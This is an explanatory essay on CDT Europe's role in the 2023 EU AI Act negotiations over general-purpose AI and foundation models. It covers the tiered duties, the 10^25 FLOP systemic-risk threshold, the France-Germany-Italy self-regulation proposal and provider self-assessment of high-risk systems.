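# CDT Europe on general-purpose AI and foundation models in the EU AI Act negotiations

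## What was being negotiated, and who is CDT Europe?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, then had to agree on the same text. They negotiated it from June to December 2023. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) counts general-purpose AI among the most controversial subjects of those months. The dispute centred on foundation models, such as the GPT-4 model behind ChatGPT, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The negotiators disagreed over whether the companies that build such models should have legal duties of their own, or whether the law should bind only those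 who turn the models into products and put them to use.

CDT Europe, a digital-rights organisation in Brussels, was one of the groups trying to influence the Act from outside.

### The organisation and its allies

CDT Europe is the European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), which also has an office in Washington. According to CDT Europe's *Europe Office* page, it is an international not-for-profit under Belgian law with its own board, and it takes no donations from private companies. Its supporters in 2022 included the Open Society Foundations, the European AI & Society Fund and the Mozilla Foundation. The AI Act was one of several issues its small team worked on, along with online speech and government surveillance.

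Iverna McGowan, CDT Europe's director, was its main public voice in 2023. *EU Tech Policy Brief* (Reis and Ceraulo, 2023), the September newsletter, lists McGowan, Asha Allen and Ophélie Stockhem as contacts and reports McGowan's press comments on AI and repression in the Gulf states. The office's fullest running commentary on the Act was a separate newsletter, the AI Bulletin, by Rachele Ceraulo and Vânia Reis. The office also lobbied in person. *EU AI Act Advances; SCOTUS Protects Free Speech Online* (CDT, 2023), the May newsletter of its parent organisation, reported that CDT Europe was convening stakeholders and meeting national governments.

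Much of this work was collective. During the negotiations, CDT ran an AI Coordination Group where leaders of civil society organisations planned strategy and joint efforts, according to CDT's *The EU's AI Act Is Finalized; a Mixed Bag for Human Rights*, published in March 2024. In July 2023 more than 150 organisations asked negotiators to place clear obligations on providers of general-purpose AI, so that smaller companies and users would not carry burdens better suited to the original developers. Statewatch's *EU: Civil society calls for rights to be prioritised* does not list CDT Europe among the signatories. CDT Europe did sign a letter that 60 organisations sent during the final negotiation, which ARTICLE 19's *EU: AI Act negotiators must not trade away our rights* reproduces. That letter concerns police AI, biometric surveillance and emotion recognition, and does not mention foundation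 models.

### How a trilogue works

A trilogue is an informal meeting at which representatives of Parliament, Council and Commission try to agree on a compromise text. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, yet most EU law is now worked out in them. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 973 trilogues in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term.

Before the talks start, Parliament and Council each adopt a negotiating position. A rapporteur, the member in charge of the file, leads Parliament's team; the AI Act had two, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the governments, and from July 2023 that was Spain. Staff handle the technical points in separate meetings. The July issue of *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin* (Ceraulo and Reis, 2023) reported that the institutions had announced as many as 13 of these for that summer.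 Everyone works from a four-column table, with one column for each of the three institutions' positions and a fourth for the compromise wording as it emerges. Parliament and Council must still formally approve the result, but they mostly do so without substantial changes, as the EU's General Court observed in a 2018 judgment that Del Monte cites.

So the public cannot watch the meetings that matter most. *Transparency of the EU legislative process* (2025), a briefing by the environmental law group ClientEarth, says that outsiders see the opening positions and the outcome, but little in between except oral updates in a parliamentary committee. Anyone may request documents, but the institutions can take up to 30 working days to give a first answer. When ClientEarth asked the Council for the dates and agendas of talks on a packaging law, the Council replied nine days after the deal was reached.

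The public could see some material from the AI Act talks. In July 2023 a campaigner for the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory asked Parliament for the latest four-column table, and Parliament pointed him to a version already on its website. The exchange is preserved in Vranken (2023), *Trilogue AI Act*. That version of the table dated from 23 June, before the first full negotiating session on 18 July, so it was of little use for learning what the negotiators were conceding.

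Informal access was very uneven. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with companies and trade associations and twelve with civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and meeting counts do not measure persuasion. Meta sent governments a 134-page imitation of the four-column table, with its own suggested wording in the last column. Few rights groups could have produced a document like that. The June issue of *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin* (Ceraulo and Reis, 2023) called trilogues opaque, with little room for civil society, and urged negotiators to consult outside experts this time.

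### Models, systems and who answers for them

Suppose an AI lab trains a large language model. A software firm builds a recruitment tool on top of it that reads CVs and ranks applicants. An employer buys the tool and uses the ranking to decide whom to interview.

The language model is a *model* with many uses, and nobody made it specifically for hiring. The recruitment tool is an *AI system*, a product with a purpose and an interface. In the final Act's terms, the lab is the *provider* of the model. The software firm is the provider of the recruitment tool and also a *downstream provider*, because it builds its own system on someone else's model. The employer is the *deployer*. Earlier drafts called the employer the "user", which A&O Shearman's *European Parliament committees adopt their vision on the AI Act proposal* describes as counter-intuitive. Parliament proposed the change to "deployer".

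Suppose the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men. The cause may lie in the lab's training data, in the way the software firm adapted the model, or in the criteria the employer typed in. The employer probably cannot tell which, and the software firm may not be able to either if the lab does not disclose what went into the model. A law that binds only the software firm and the employer makes them responsible for defects they cannot inspect, but to bind the lab as well, lawmakers must decide what obligations a company has for a product whose eventual uses it does not know.

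The chain is shorter if the employer pastes the CVs into ChatGPT, because there is no software firm in the middle. Such a chatbot is a general-purpose AI *system*, meaning a model plus the software around it. The drafts varied in how they treated such systems.

### From no rules to three tiers

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. The EU would ban a few applications, impose strict requirements on "high-risk" ones such as recruitment, require some openness about others and leave the rest alone. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) points out that the proposal had no provisions on general-purpose AI. In the hiring example, the software firm and the employer would have had duties, but the lab would not.

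The Council changed this in steps under successive presidencies. Slovenia added an article that kept general-purpose AI outside the law until someone sold or used it for a purpose the law covered. France then proposed certain duties for general-purpose AI that might end up in high-risk uses, and the Czech presidency wanted such AI to meet all the high-risk requirements. The governments adopted their position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under that position, the high-risk rules would not apply directly. The Commission would specify how they should apply in a later set of detailed rules, called an implementing act, after an impact assessment, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022).

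Parliament was still working on its position, so it had to deal with ChatGPT directly. In March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache proposed classifying as high-risk AI that produces complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that carry no risk at all. Parliament dropped the idea and wrote a separate set of duties for foundation models, Article 28b, which would apply regardless of how a model was later used. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act* file).

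The law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2023) set out the article's main duties as the committees had agreed them in May. A provider of a foundation model would have to:

- show, through design, testing and analysis, that it identifies and reduces reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
- examine whether its data sources are suitable and whether they may be biased;
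- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- meet sustainability standards;
- write technical documentation and usable instructions for companies that build on the model;
- register the model in an EU database before making it available.

Providers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, would also have to disclose that their output was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. In the hiring example, the lab would now have to look for bias in its data, and the software firm would get documentation it could use.

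Rights groups and industry lobbyists were both dissatisfied. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of rights groups, complained that Parliament's text covered less than its earlier work on general-purpose systems had. Google told governments in September that the rules should apply only to the most capable foundation models, and only when someone deploys them for high-risk uses. That would have restored most of the 2021 arrangement.

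The compromise that emerged in October graded duties by a model's power or reach. At the session of 2 and 3 October, the Commission orally suggested two tiers, according to a press report cited in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Spain then circulated a version with three. All foundation models would face transparency requirements: documentation of the model and its training, evaluation against benchmarks, and the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. "Very capable" models, which Spain proposed to identify by the amount of computation used in training, would also be tested by outside red-teamers. The third tier would cover general-purpose systems with very large numbers of business or private users.

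These details come from critics of the plan. *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by the European AI Forum, the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, accepted the idea of tiers but rejected computation as the measure. The signatories argued that computation measures a model's size, not its danger, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. The objection is fair, though a regulator can check a number more easily than a description such as "very capable".

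On the eve of the 24 October session, Tudorache told Fleming-Jones (2023), for *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*, that he saw no scenario in which the duties on foundation models would disappear, but that it was still open which models they should cover. The session seemed to confirm this. According to Kohn and van Neerven, agreement on the tiered approach appeared to be within reach, with Parliament giving up its plan to apply the same rules to every foundation model. But the negotiators had agreed only on a direction. IAPP's *EU on cusp of agreement on AI Act* (2023) mentions only "general guidance" on foundation models, and Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* cites reports that most of the matters discussed that day remained unresolved. The negotiators set their next session for 6 December. In November, France, Germany and Italy came out against any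 binding rules for foundation models.

### Categories of risk or people's rights

CDT Europe had formed its general view of the Act before the dispute over foundation models began. In the July 2023 bulletin, Ceraulo and Reis wrote that the office had consistently warned about the limits of a risk-based approach to regulating AI and had argued for a rights-based one. They did not define that approach further, and the only practical conclusion they drew from it was support for fundamental rights impact assessments, in which deployers check how a system may affect people's rights before using it.

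Under a risk-based law, the requirements depend first on what the tool is for. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, so the software firm must meet the requirements and complete an assessment before it sells the tool. A good argument for this approach is that the maker of a spelling checker should not bear the same compliance costs as a company whose product helps decide who gets a job. But it makes the classification very important, and in October the negotiators were working on exemptions from the high-risk category. Morgan Lewis' *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023) describes an exemption for "purely accessory" systems, such as tools that do not influence a decision like a job offer. A software firm could try to argue that its ranking is only advice and the recruiter decides, even though a recruiter with hundreds of applications may never look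 past the top of the list.

A rights-based law would begin with the job applicant, who has no role in the chain of provider, downstream provider and deployer. It would address whether she knows that software ranked her, whether she can get an explanation and complain to an authority with the power to act, and whether the employer asked beforehand which groups might lose out. CDT's chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, raised the first of these issues about American law in May 2023, saying that job applicants do not know whether an AI tool is screening them. In Brussels, Ceraulo and Reis urged the Council in their June bulletin to accept a complaint mechanism like Parliament's, with penalties for harm.

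Parliament's text combined the two approaches by keeping the risk categories and adding individual rights. The combination was imperfect because the right to an explanation covered only decisions that relied on a high-risk system. An applicant ranked by an exempt tool would have had no such right.

The implications of starting from rights are less clear for the lab, which never deals with the applicant. One possible implication is that bias in a model is best caught before dozens of software firms build on it, and Gstrein and colleagues report that Parliament reasoned along these lines. CDT Europe could easily have made the same argument, but neither the June nor the July bulletin discusses Article 28b.

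## What did CDT Europe say about self-regulation for foundation models?

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct instead of duties written into the AI Act. No public response from CDT Europe has been found. The closest statement is its July warning about voluntary measures, which concerned a different code.

### The November deadlock

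The objections surfaced before the three governments put them in writing. At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working group, some governments opposed any regulation of foundation models. Kohn and van Neerven date this to 9 November and mention reports that Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) and Bareis (2023) date the breakdown to 10 November. By then, the larger member states had turned against the tiered approach.

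On Parliament's side, Benifei said on 15 November that the talks might move forward if the negotiators left foundation models out of the text and dealt with them later, through implementing acts and a future AI body, though he did not want that outcome. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports his remarks and says the three governments circulated their non-paper on Saturday 18 November. Another technical meeting on 27 November made no progress on the issue, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

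By then the Commission had drafted a compromise that avoided the term "foundation models", according to *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023). It would require makers of particularly powerful "general-purpose AI models" to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer thought this was far weaker than what Parliament wanted, but it kept some duties in the law.

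Several commentators attributed the governments' change of course to two companies. The German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, a German developer with money from SAP and Bosch. In France, Cédric O, a close ally of President Macron and his digital minister until 2022, had co-founded the start-up Mistral and was leading its lobbying. Meyer presents these connections as the likely motive. Jascha Bareis, writing on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), said more definitely that the governments had acted under pressure from both firms. The connections do not prove why the governments changed course. Aleph Alpha's public position was also milder than the German government's, since it signed the European AI Forum's joint statement, which accepted the idea of tiers.

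### What the three governments proposed

In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, a short list of points, France, Germany and Italy started from the position that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such". They therefore separated models from general-purpose AI systems and accepted rules for the systems. Meyer explained that, in practice, the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

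For foundation models, the governments opposed "un-tested norms" and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The codes could draw on the Hiroshima process, in which the G7 countries were agreeing on principles for AI, and on Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged voluntary codes for AI that was not high-risk.

Each developer would publish a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments said it might include, for example, the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming. An AI governance body could help write guidelines and could check the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make suspected violations public.

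Nobody would face sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during an observation period and did not correct the problem, a sanction system "could then be set up", after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment.

Only the model card was mandatory, and the governments did not explain what would make it so. Calling the card mandatory meant very little unless the Act required it, in which case developers would have a statutory duty with no penalty for breaching it. The governments also opposed a two-tier approach to foundation models without giving a reason.

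Parliament's Article 28b would have required the lab in the hiring example to reduce the risks it could foresee. The non-paper would only have required it to publish a model card, which might include the results of any bias studies it had done. The lab could have disclosed a serious bias without fixing it and still complied.

### What CDT Europe had published

CDT Europe wrote very little about foundation models in 2023. Ceraulo and Reis's June comparison of the Council and Parliament texts covered police exemptions, facial recognition, the high-risk list and the right to complain, but not the duties of model developers. The term "foundation model" appears in the July bulletin only in a reading list, in the title of a study of whether providers complied with the draft Act. The item on the Act in Reis and Ceraulo's September brief is about biometric surveillance.

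The July warning stemmed from an EU-US ministerial meeting in Sweden where, on 31 May, Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the Commission, announced plans for an AI code of conduct. The Commission argued that voluntary standards could bridge the gap until formal rules took effect. Ceraulo and Reis responded that there was a risk "that some jurisdiction will never go beyond voluntary measures", and advised treating such approaches with caution. Givens, CDT's chief executive, spoke on the same panel as Vestager. She urged officials and standard-setters to consider fundamental rights when developing frameworks for managing AI risk, advice that could apply to voluntary or binding frameworks.

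The July sentence applies fairly well to the November proposal. The EU-US code was meant to last only until legislation arrived, whereas the three governments wanted a code to replace part of the legislation, so the risk of never moving beyond voluntary measures was arguably greater. CDT Europe did not draw this inference in July, before the non-paper existed. Ceraulo and Reis also advised caution rather than opposition, so someone who shared their worry might have accepted a code with a fixed date for binding rules.

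CDT Europe would probably have thought a code without sanctions too weak, judging by its comments on the Digital Services Act. That law regulates online platforms and began to apply to the largest ones in August 2023. McGowan, CDT Europe's director, told reporters that it needed rigorous enforcement by independent and well-resourced national authorities, with a formal role for civil society in overseeing them. But CDT Europe did not object to non-binding standards in principle. In the same month, it urged the Commission to align the Digital Services Act with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not legally binding on companies.

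### Meetings and letters in the autumn

On 11 October, CDT Europe hosted a roundtable for civil society groups with the Spanish presidency and high-level representatives of 15 member states, according to CDT's *2023 Annual Report* (2024). Foundation models may well have come up, since the Commission had suggested tiers at a negotiating session about a week earlier, but CDT describes the subject only as how the Act should safeguard human rights. Later that month, CDT Europe attended a UN human rights office event where participants discussed how the Guiding Principles could help in designing risk assessments for generative AI.

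Neither of the joint letters mentions foundation models, so they are not evidence of CDT Europe's position on self-regulation. CDT Europe signed the December letter on police AI, but it is not among the twelve signatories of the 23 October letter that appears in Amnesty International's *Parliament must stand strong on AI Act fundamental rights protections* (2023).

After the UK's AI Safety Summit in early November, CDT Europe's American parent, CDT, joined other civil society participants in calling for "regulatory action" on AI, according to CDT's *November Newsletter*. That call is hard to reconcile with leaving developers to regulate themselves, but it was general and came before the non-paper circulated. CDT's *December Newsletter* (2023) has no item on the non-paper or the Act, although it mentions an event CDT held with a US government agency on the risks and benefits of open foundation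 models.

CDT Europe may still have responded, in private or in one of its bulletins. It continued to publish on the Act, and European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal* cites an AI Bulletin on the December agreement. The silence is most likely because a small office was focused on other issues. When CDT later summed up its work on the Act, it called fundamental rights impact assessments a success and said the limits on biometric surveillance and predictive policing were too weak.

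### Does the risk lie in the use or in the model?

Others argued about self-regulation in detail. The three governments mainly claimed that the risks lie in applications. The same language model can rank job applicants and translate recipes, but only the ranking can keep someone from getting a job. Much of the industry agreed. When the negotiators included rules for models in December, DOT Europe (2023), an association of internet companies, complained that they had departed from the Act's original focus on risky uses.

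Defenders of this view also said that no other product is regulated at the level of the model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called this unconvincing in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) because companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, which makes the models themselves products. Rules for systems would also do little to prevent some misuse. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software will not carry out a deployer's legal duties, so the developer is the only party on which a regulator can usefully impose them.

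The governments partly conceded this in the non-paper. They wanted the codes to secure foundation models against abuse, and suggested that model cards report on bias and red-teaming. They would have had little reason to ask for this if all the risk arose later. Their real disagreement was over whether the law should require the safeguards, and who should check them.

### Can downstream firms fix what they cannot inspect?

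The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argued in *Europe’s imperative to shape a safe AI future* that government rules would fall mainly on everyday uses of AI and on smaller businesses, while a handful of large technology companies regulated themselves.

To address this, the governments proposed model cards, which would help somewhat by passing information down the chain. The software firm in the hiring example might learn from the card that the lab had tested for gender bias in English text but not in German. The firm could then choose another model or run its own tests. But it could not make the lab do the missing tests or retrain the model, and if only a few labs sold models good enough for the job, it could not easily switch.

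The governments' position has some merit, because the software firm knows about hiring and the lab does not. The firm can give its tool pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the rankings, without seeing inside the model. No lab could run such a test for every possible use. This is a good reason to give the firm duties, but not a reason to exempt the lab. Months before the non-paper, a group led by researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere had argued that the EU should regulate general-purpose AI across its whole life cycle and not exempt the original developers. Another 57 institutions and individuals signed on, according to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*.

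### Would a code without sanctions bind anyone?

On Verfassungsblog, Bareis dismissed the proposal as a declaration of lofty principles, with no external check and no way to punish those who ignored them. This is slightly unfair, because the governance body could check the cards and publish suspected violations, and a developer that sells to banks and hospitals would not want the publicity. But the governments wrote only that the body "could" check, and that cards must address "some level of transparency and security", which a developer could satisfy with a card containing very little information.

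Sanctions would also have taken a long time to introduce. The Act itself had already taken two and a half years, and a later sanction system, with its own impact assessment, might well have needed new legislation. Even then, the penalties the governments had in mind were only for breaches of transparency, so a developer that published an accurate model card about an unsafe model would not have been penalised.

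The best argument for waiting is that nobody in 2023 knew much about how to test these models. Parliament's text required "appropriate" levels of predictability and safety, and companies could not have known in advance what would satisfy a regulator. Developers can revise a code much faster than legislators can amend a statute, and legislators might have learned from an observation period which duties were worth making law.

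That is a reasonable argument against writing detailed tests into the Act, but a weaker one against basic duties. Even Axel Voss, a conservative who had criticised the rapporteurs' early plan for ChatGPT, rejected the non-paper. Meyer reports him saying that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information obligations, which Parliament was already asking for. If developers intended to do these things anyway, a legal duty would mainly have added a possible penalty.

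### Would legal duties hurt European start-ups?

France, Germany and Italy wanted European companies to emerge in what they called the global race of AI, and said that unnecessary administrative burdens would hold back Europe's ability to innovate. The worry is sensible, because compliance has fixed costs and a young company such as Mistral has fewer people to share the work than Google. After the December deal, the tech lobby group CCIA Europe similarly warned in *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) that the Act could drive away European champions.

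But the governments offered no estimate of the costs, and these grounds don't easily explain their opposition to tiers. A tiered law would have reserved the strictest duties for the most powerful models, which were then mostly American. Rejecting it makes sense if the governments expected Mistral or Aleph Alpha to reach the upper tier soon, but is harder to justify as help for small companies in general, since many of them build on other companies' models and would have benefited from better information about those models. Self-regulation would also have relieved OpenAI and Google of the same duties.

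European business was also divided. Meyer notes that industry lobbied hard against rules for foundation models, while the creative sector wanted them, largely so that developers would have to disclose where their training data came from. A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November to warn against dropping foundation models from the Act.

CDT's own comment on regulation and innovation that autumn was about American law. According to CDT's *AI Regulation Heats Up* (2023), Givens told a US Senate forum on 24 October that Congress should reject the idea that addressing AI's harms runs counter to innovation.

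## What did the December 2023 deal require, and how did CDT Europe react?

The December 2023 deal wrote binding duties for model developers into the law, despite opposition from France, Germany and Italy. For most models, these duties amount to documentation. CDT Europe's one known objection to the deal was to a rule that lets companies judge for themselves whether their AI systems are high-risk, not to the duties for model developers.

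Agence Europe reported that the negotiators began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and agreed on foundation models within the first 22 hours. They spent Friday 8 December on police and security uses and finished shortly before midnight. On foundation models, Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, and that the codes the three governments wanted would remain only as an aid to compliance.

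That is true of the form of the rules but less so of their content. Parliament's Article 28b would have required every foundation model provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. The deal kept such a duty only for models with "systemic risk", so the outcome looks more like the tiered approach Spain had circulated in October. The final Act also replaced Parliament's term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI (GPAI) model".

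### What every model provider owes

Article 53 of the Act, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in its current wording, contains four main duties. A provider of a GPAI model must:

- write technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and give this to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties;
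- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models.

The second duty matters most for the software firm in the hiring example. It legally requires the kind of disclosure that the three governments would have left to model cards. But the lab may protect its trade secrets, and Article 53, like the non-paper, does not require the lab to correct a bias it finds.

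Open-source models without systemic risk get a partial exemption. If the lab publishes the model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, the first two duties do not apply, but the copyright policy and the training summary are still required. This makes some sense because the software firm can download an open model and test it as much as it likes. But the firm still cannot see the training data, and the lab no longer has to tell it about known limitations.

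The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a lab with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The power to impose these fines began a year after the duties. Even with that delay, the Act is much stricter than the non-paper, which proposed no sanctions at the start.

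### What counts as systemic risk

Providers of models with systemic risk must meet all the obligations in Article 53 as well as those in Article 55. Article 55 requires them to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks.

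The definition of systemic risk, which appears alongside the provision in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, includes negative effects on fundamental rights, so in principle a lab in the upper tier has to consider the job applicant. But the risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of upper-tier models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. A lab could argue that a bias against women in ranking CVs does not qualify, because much weaker models have the same bias. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December agreement, also lists the link between systemic risk and high capability as a difficulty.

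According to RGPD's copy of *Article 51*, a model enters the category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once the training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The Commission may also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

### A model just under the threshold

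A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. The threshold applies to the total number of operations used to train a model, although Agence Europe treated it as a measure of computing speed in its report on the deal.

Outsiders can estimate the total from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in its training text. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, which makes about six per parameter per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) sets out this approximation.

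Suppose the lab's model has 100 billion parameters and the lab trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 operations

The model is 10% below the threshold. It is still clearly a GPAI model, because the European Commission's guidelines set the GPAI cutoff at 10^23 operations for models that can generate language, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page. The lab therefore has to meet the four duties in Article 53 but none in Article 55. If it releases the model as open source, it has to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary.

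With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25, and the lab would have to notify the Commission. Article 52 gives it two weeks from the moment it knows that it will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished (Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* reproduces the wording). The lab could then contest the presumption of systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, it would have to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

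Two trillion tokens greatly change a provider's obligations, even though they barely change what its model can do. Any numerical threshold has this problem. The more serious problem is that computation has become a poorer guide to capability since 2023, because developers now get more out of each operation. Suppose a model needed 3 × 10^25 operations in 2023, and better data and training methods have since cut the requirement by a factor of ten. A new model with the same abilities would need 3 × 10^24, so the presumption would not apply to it. The threshold can also cover too many models. As the leading developers advance, a model trained with older methods and slightly more than 10^25 operations may be far behind the most advanced.

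The European AI Forum and its co-signatories correctly predicted in 2023 that any fixed number would soon be out of date. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and its page on GPAI obligations describes it as "currently under review". In the meantime, the Commission can partly make up for the outdated number by designating individual models. It can consider how many businesses and people use a model, how autonomously it can act and what tools it has access to, so the lab's model could end up in the upper tier at 9 × 10^24 operations if half of Europe's recruitment software ran on it.

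Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, quoted in European AI Fund's round-up of reactions, said that in practice only OpenAI's GPT-4 was above the threshold when the negotiators agreed on it, though Google had not published a figure for its Gemini model.

### Who decides whether a system is high-risk?

The same round-up, last updated on 9 January 2024, is the only known record of CDT Europe's immediate reaction. It reports that the office's AI Bulletin raised serious concerns about self-assessment, under which the company that develops a system has a say in whether it counts as high-risk. CDT Europe thought it would be more robust to require a fundamental rights impact assessment as proof that the system was not high-risk. Neither the bulletin itself nor any comment by CDT Europe on systemic risk from those weeks has been found. The round-up's passage on general-purpose AI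 quotes only Shrishak and AlgorithmWatch, a German group that studies automated decisions.

Self-assessment applies to systems, such as the recruitment tool, not to the models underneath them. Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, any system with a use on the Act's high-risk list was automatically high-risk. Parliament wanted to let providers judge whether their system posed a significant risk, but a provider that thought its system did not would have had to notify an authority, which would then have had three months to respond. In July 2023, Ceraulo and Reis reported that some governments were interested in Parliament's approach without the notification requirement.

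The final Act comes close to what those governments wanted. Under Article 6, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human decision. The provider makes that assessment. According to *A Series on the EU AI Act*, CDT Europe's March 2024 explainer (Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan, 2024), the provider need only document the assessment and hand it over if the authorities ask. An authority can investigate when it has sufficient reason to think a provider has misclassified a system, but it must first learn about the system.

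The explainer slightly overstated the freedom this gives, because providers that opt out must also register the system in an EU database, where journalists and rights groups can look it up. The 2026 agreement to amend the Act has since weakened that safeguard. European Digital Rights objected in *AI Omnibus deal* that providers would upload less information, making it harder for outsiders to check whether they had classified their systems correctly.

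Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan did point out an important limit on self-assessment. A system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their behaviour or interests. A tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs almost certainly does this, so the software firm could not avoid high-risk status by calling its ranking mere advice. A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format probably could avoid it, and it is hard to see why it should face the same requirements.

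Other rights groups had wanted to abolish self-assessment. In a September 2023 letter, which appears in Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), 118 organisations called for a return to the automatic rule. They argued that a company subject to the law should not decide whether the law applies to it, and that authorities would lack the staff to check. CDT Europe did not sign the letter. Its proposal, as the round-up describes it, was milder, because a provider could still have claimed the exemption if it produced better evidence.

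The proposal has a practical weakness. An impact assessment covers who a particular use will affect and how, which the employer knows better than the software firm. The Act therefore assigns the assessment to certain deployers, while the provider has to classify its system before it has any customers. The round-up does not specify who would write the assessment under CDT Europe's plan. If the software firm wrote it, the firm would still be judging its own product, although an authority would at least have an assessment to read without having to request it.

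Later evidence supports the underlying worry. FRA (2025), the EU's agency for fundamental rights, interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and warned that the classification rules could create loopholes without further guidance. It also found that many people who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. This suggests that honest mistakes will be as much of a problem as evasion. It also slightly weakens the case for CDT Europe's remedy, because a company that cannot judge risks to rights will struggle to write a good impact assessment.

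Model providers have less discretion than system providers on this point. A lab that crosses the computation threshold must notify the Commission and can avoid the extra duties only by persuading it, while a software firm that thinks its tool is exempt has to justify that view only if an authority asks.

### CDT Europe's verdict on the final text

CDT Europe published its explainer on 13 March 2024, the day Parliament approved the Act. On general-purpose AI, Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan wrote that the obligations are "markedly reduced in comparison to high risk AI systems". (They worked from a draft with different numbering, in which the present Article 53 was Article 52c.)

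The comparison is accurate. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and put the system through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before selling it. The provider of an ordinary GPAI model mostly has to produce documentation. As the explainer also notes, it must keep its technical documentation ready but does not have to send it to an authority.

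Lazaro Cabrera and McGowan may not have meant this as a criticism. They described the explainer as mainly an overview, and did not say that the duties were too light or which ones they would add. Part of the difference is easy to justify, since a lab cannot arrange for a recruiter to review each ranking when it does not know whether its model will be used to rank anyone. The difference is harder to justify for data quality, because only the lab controls the training data, and Parliament had wanted it to examine its sources for bias.

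In 2023, CDT's *May Newsletter* described Parliament's text as setting obligations for developers of powerful models "with a focus on health, safety, and fundamental rights". In the final Act, only developers of upper-tier models must mitigate risks of that kind. The explainer does not mention this change, though comparing the two texts would have made a sharper point.

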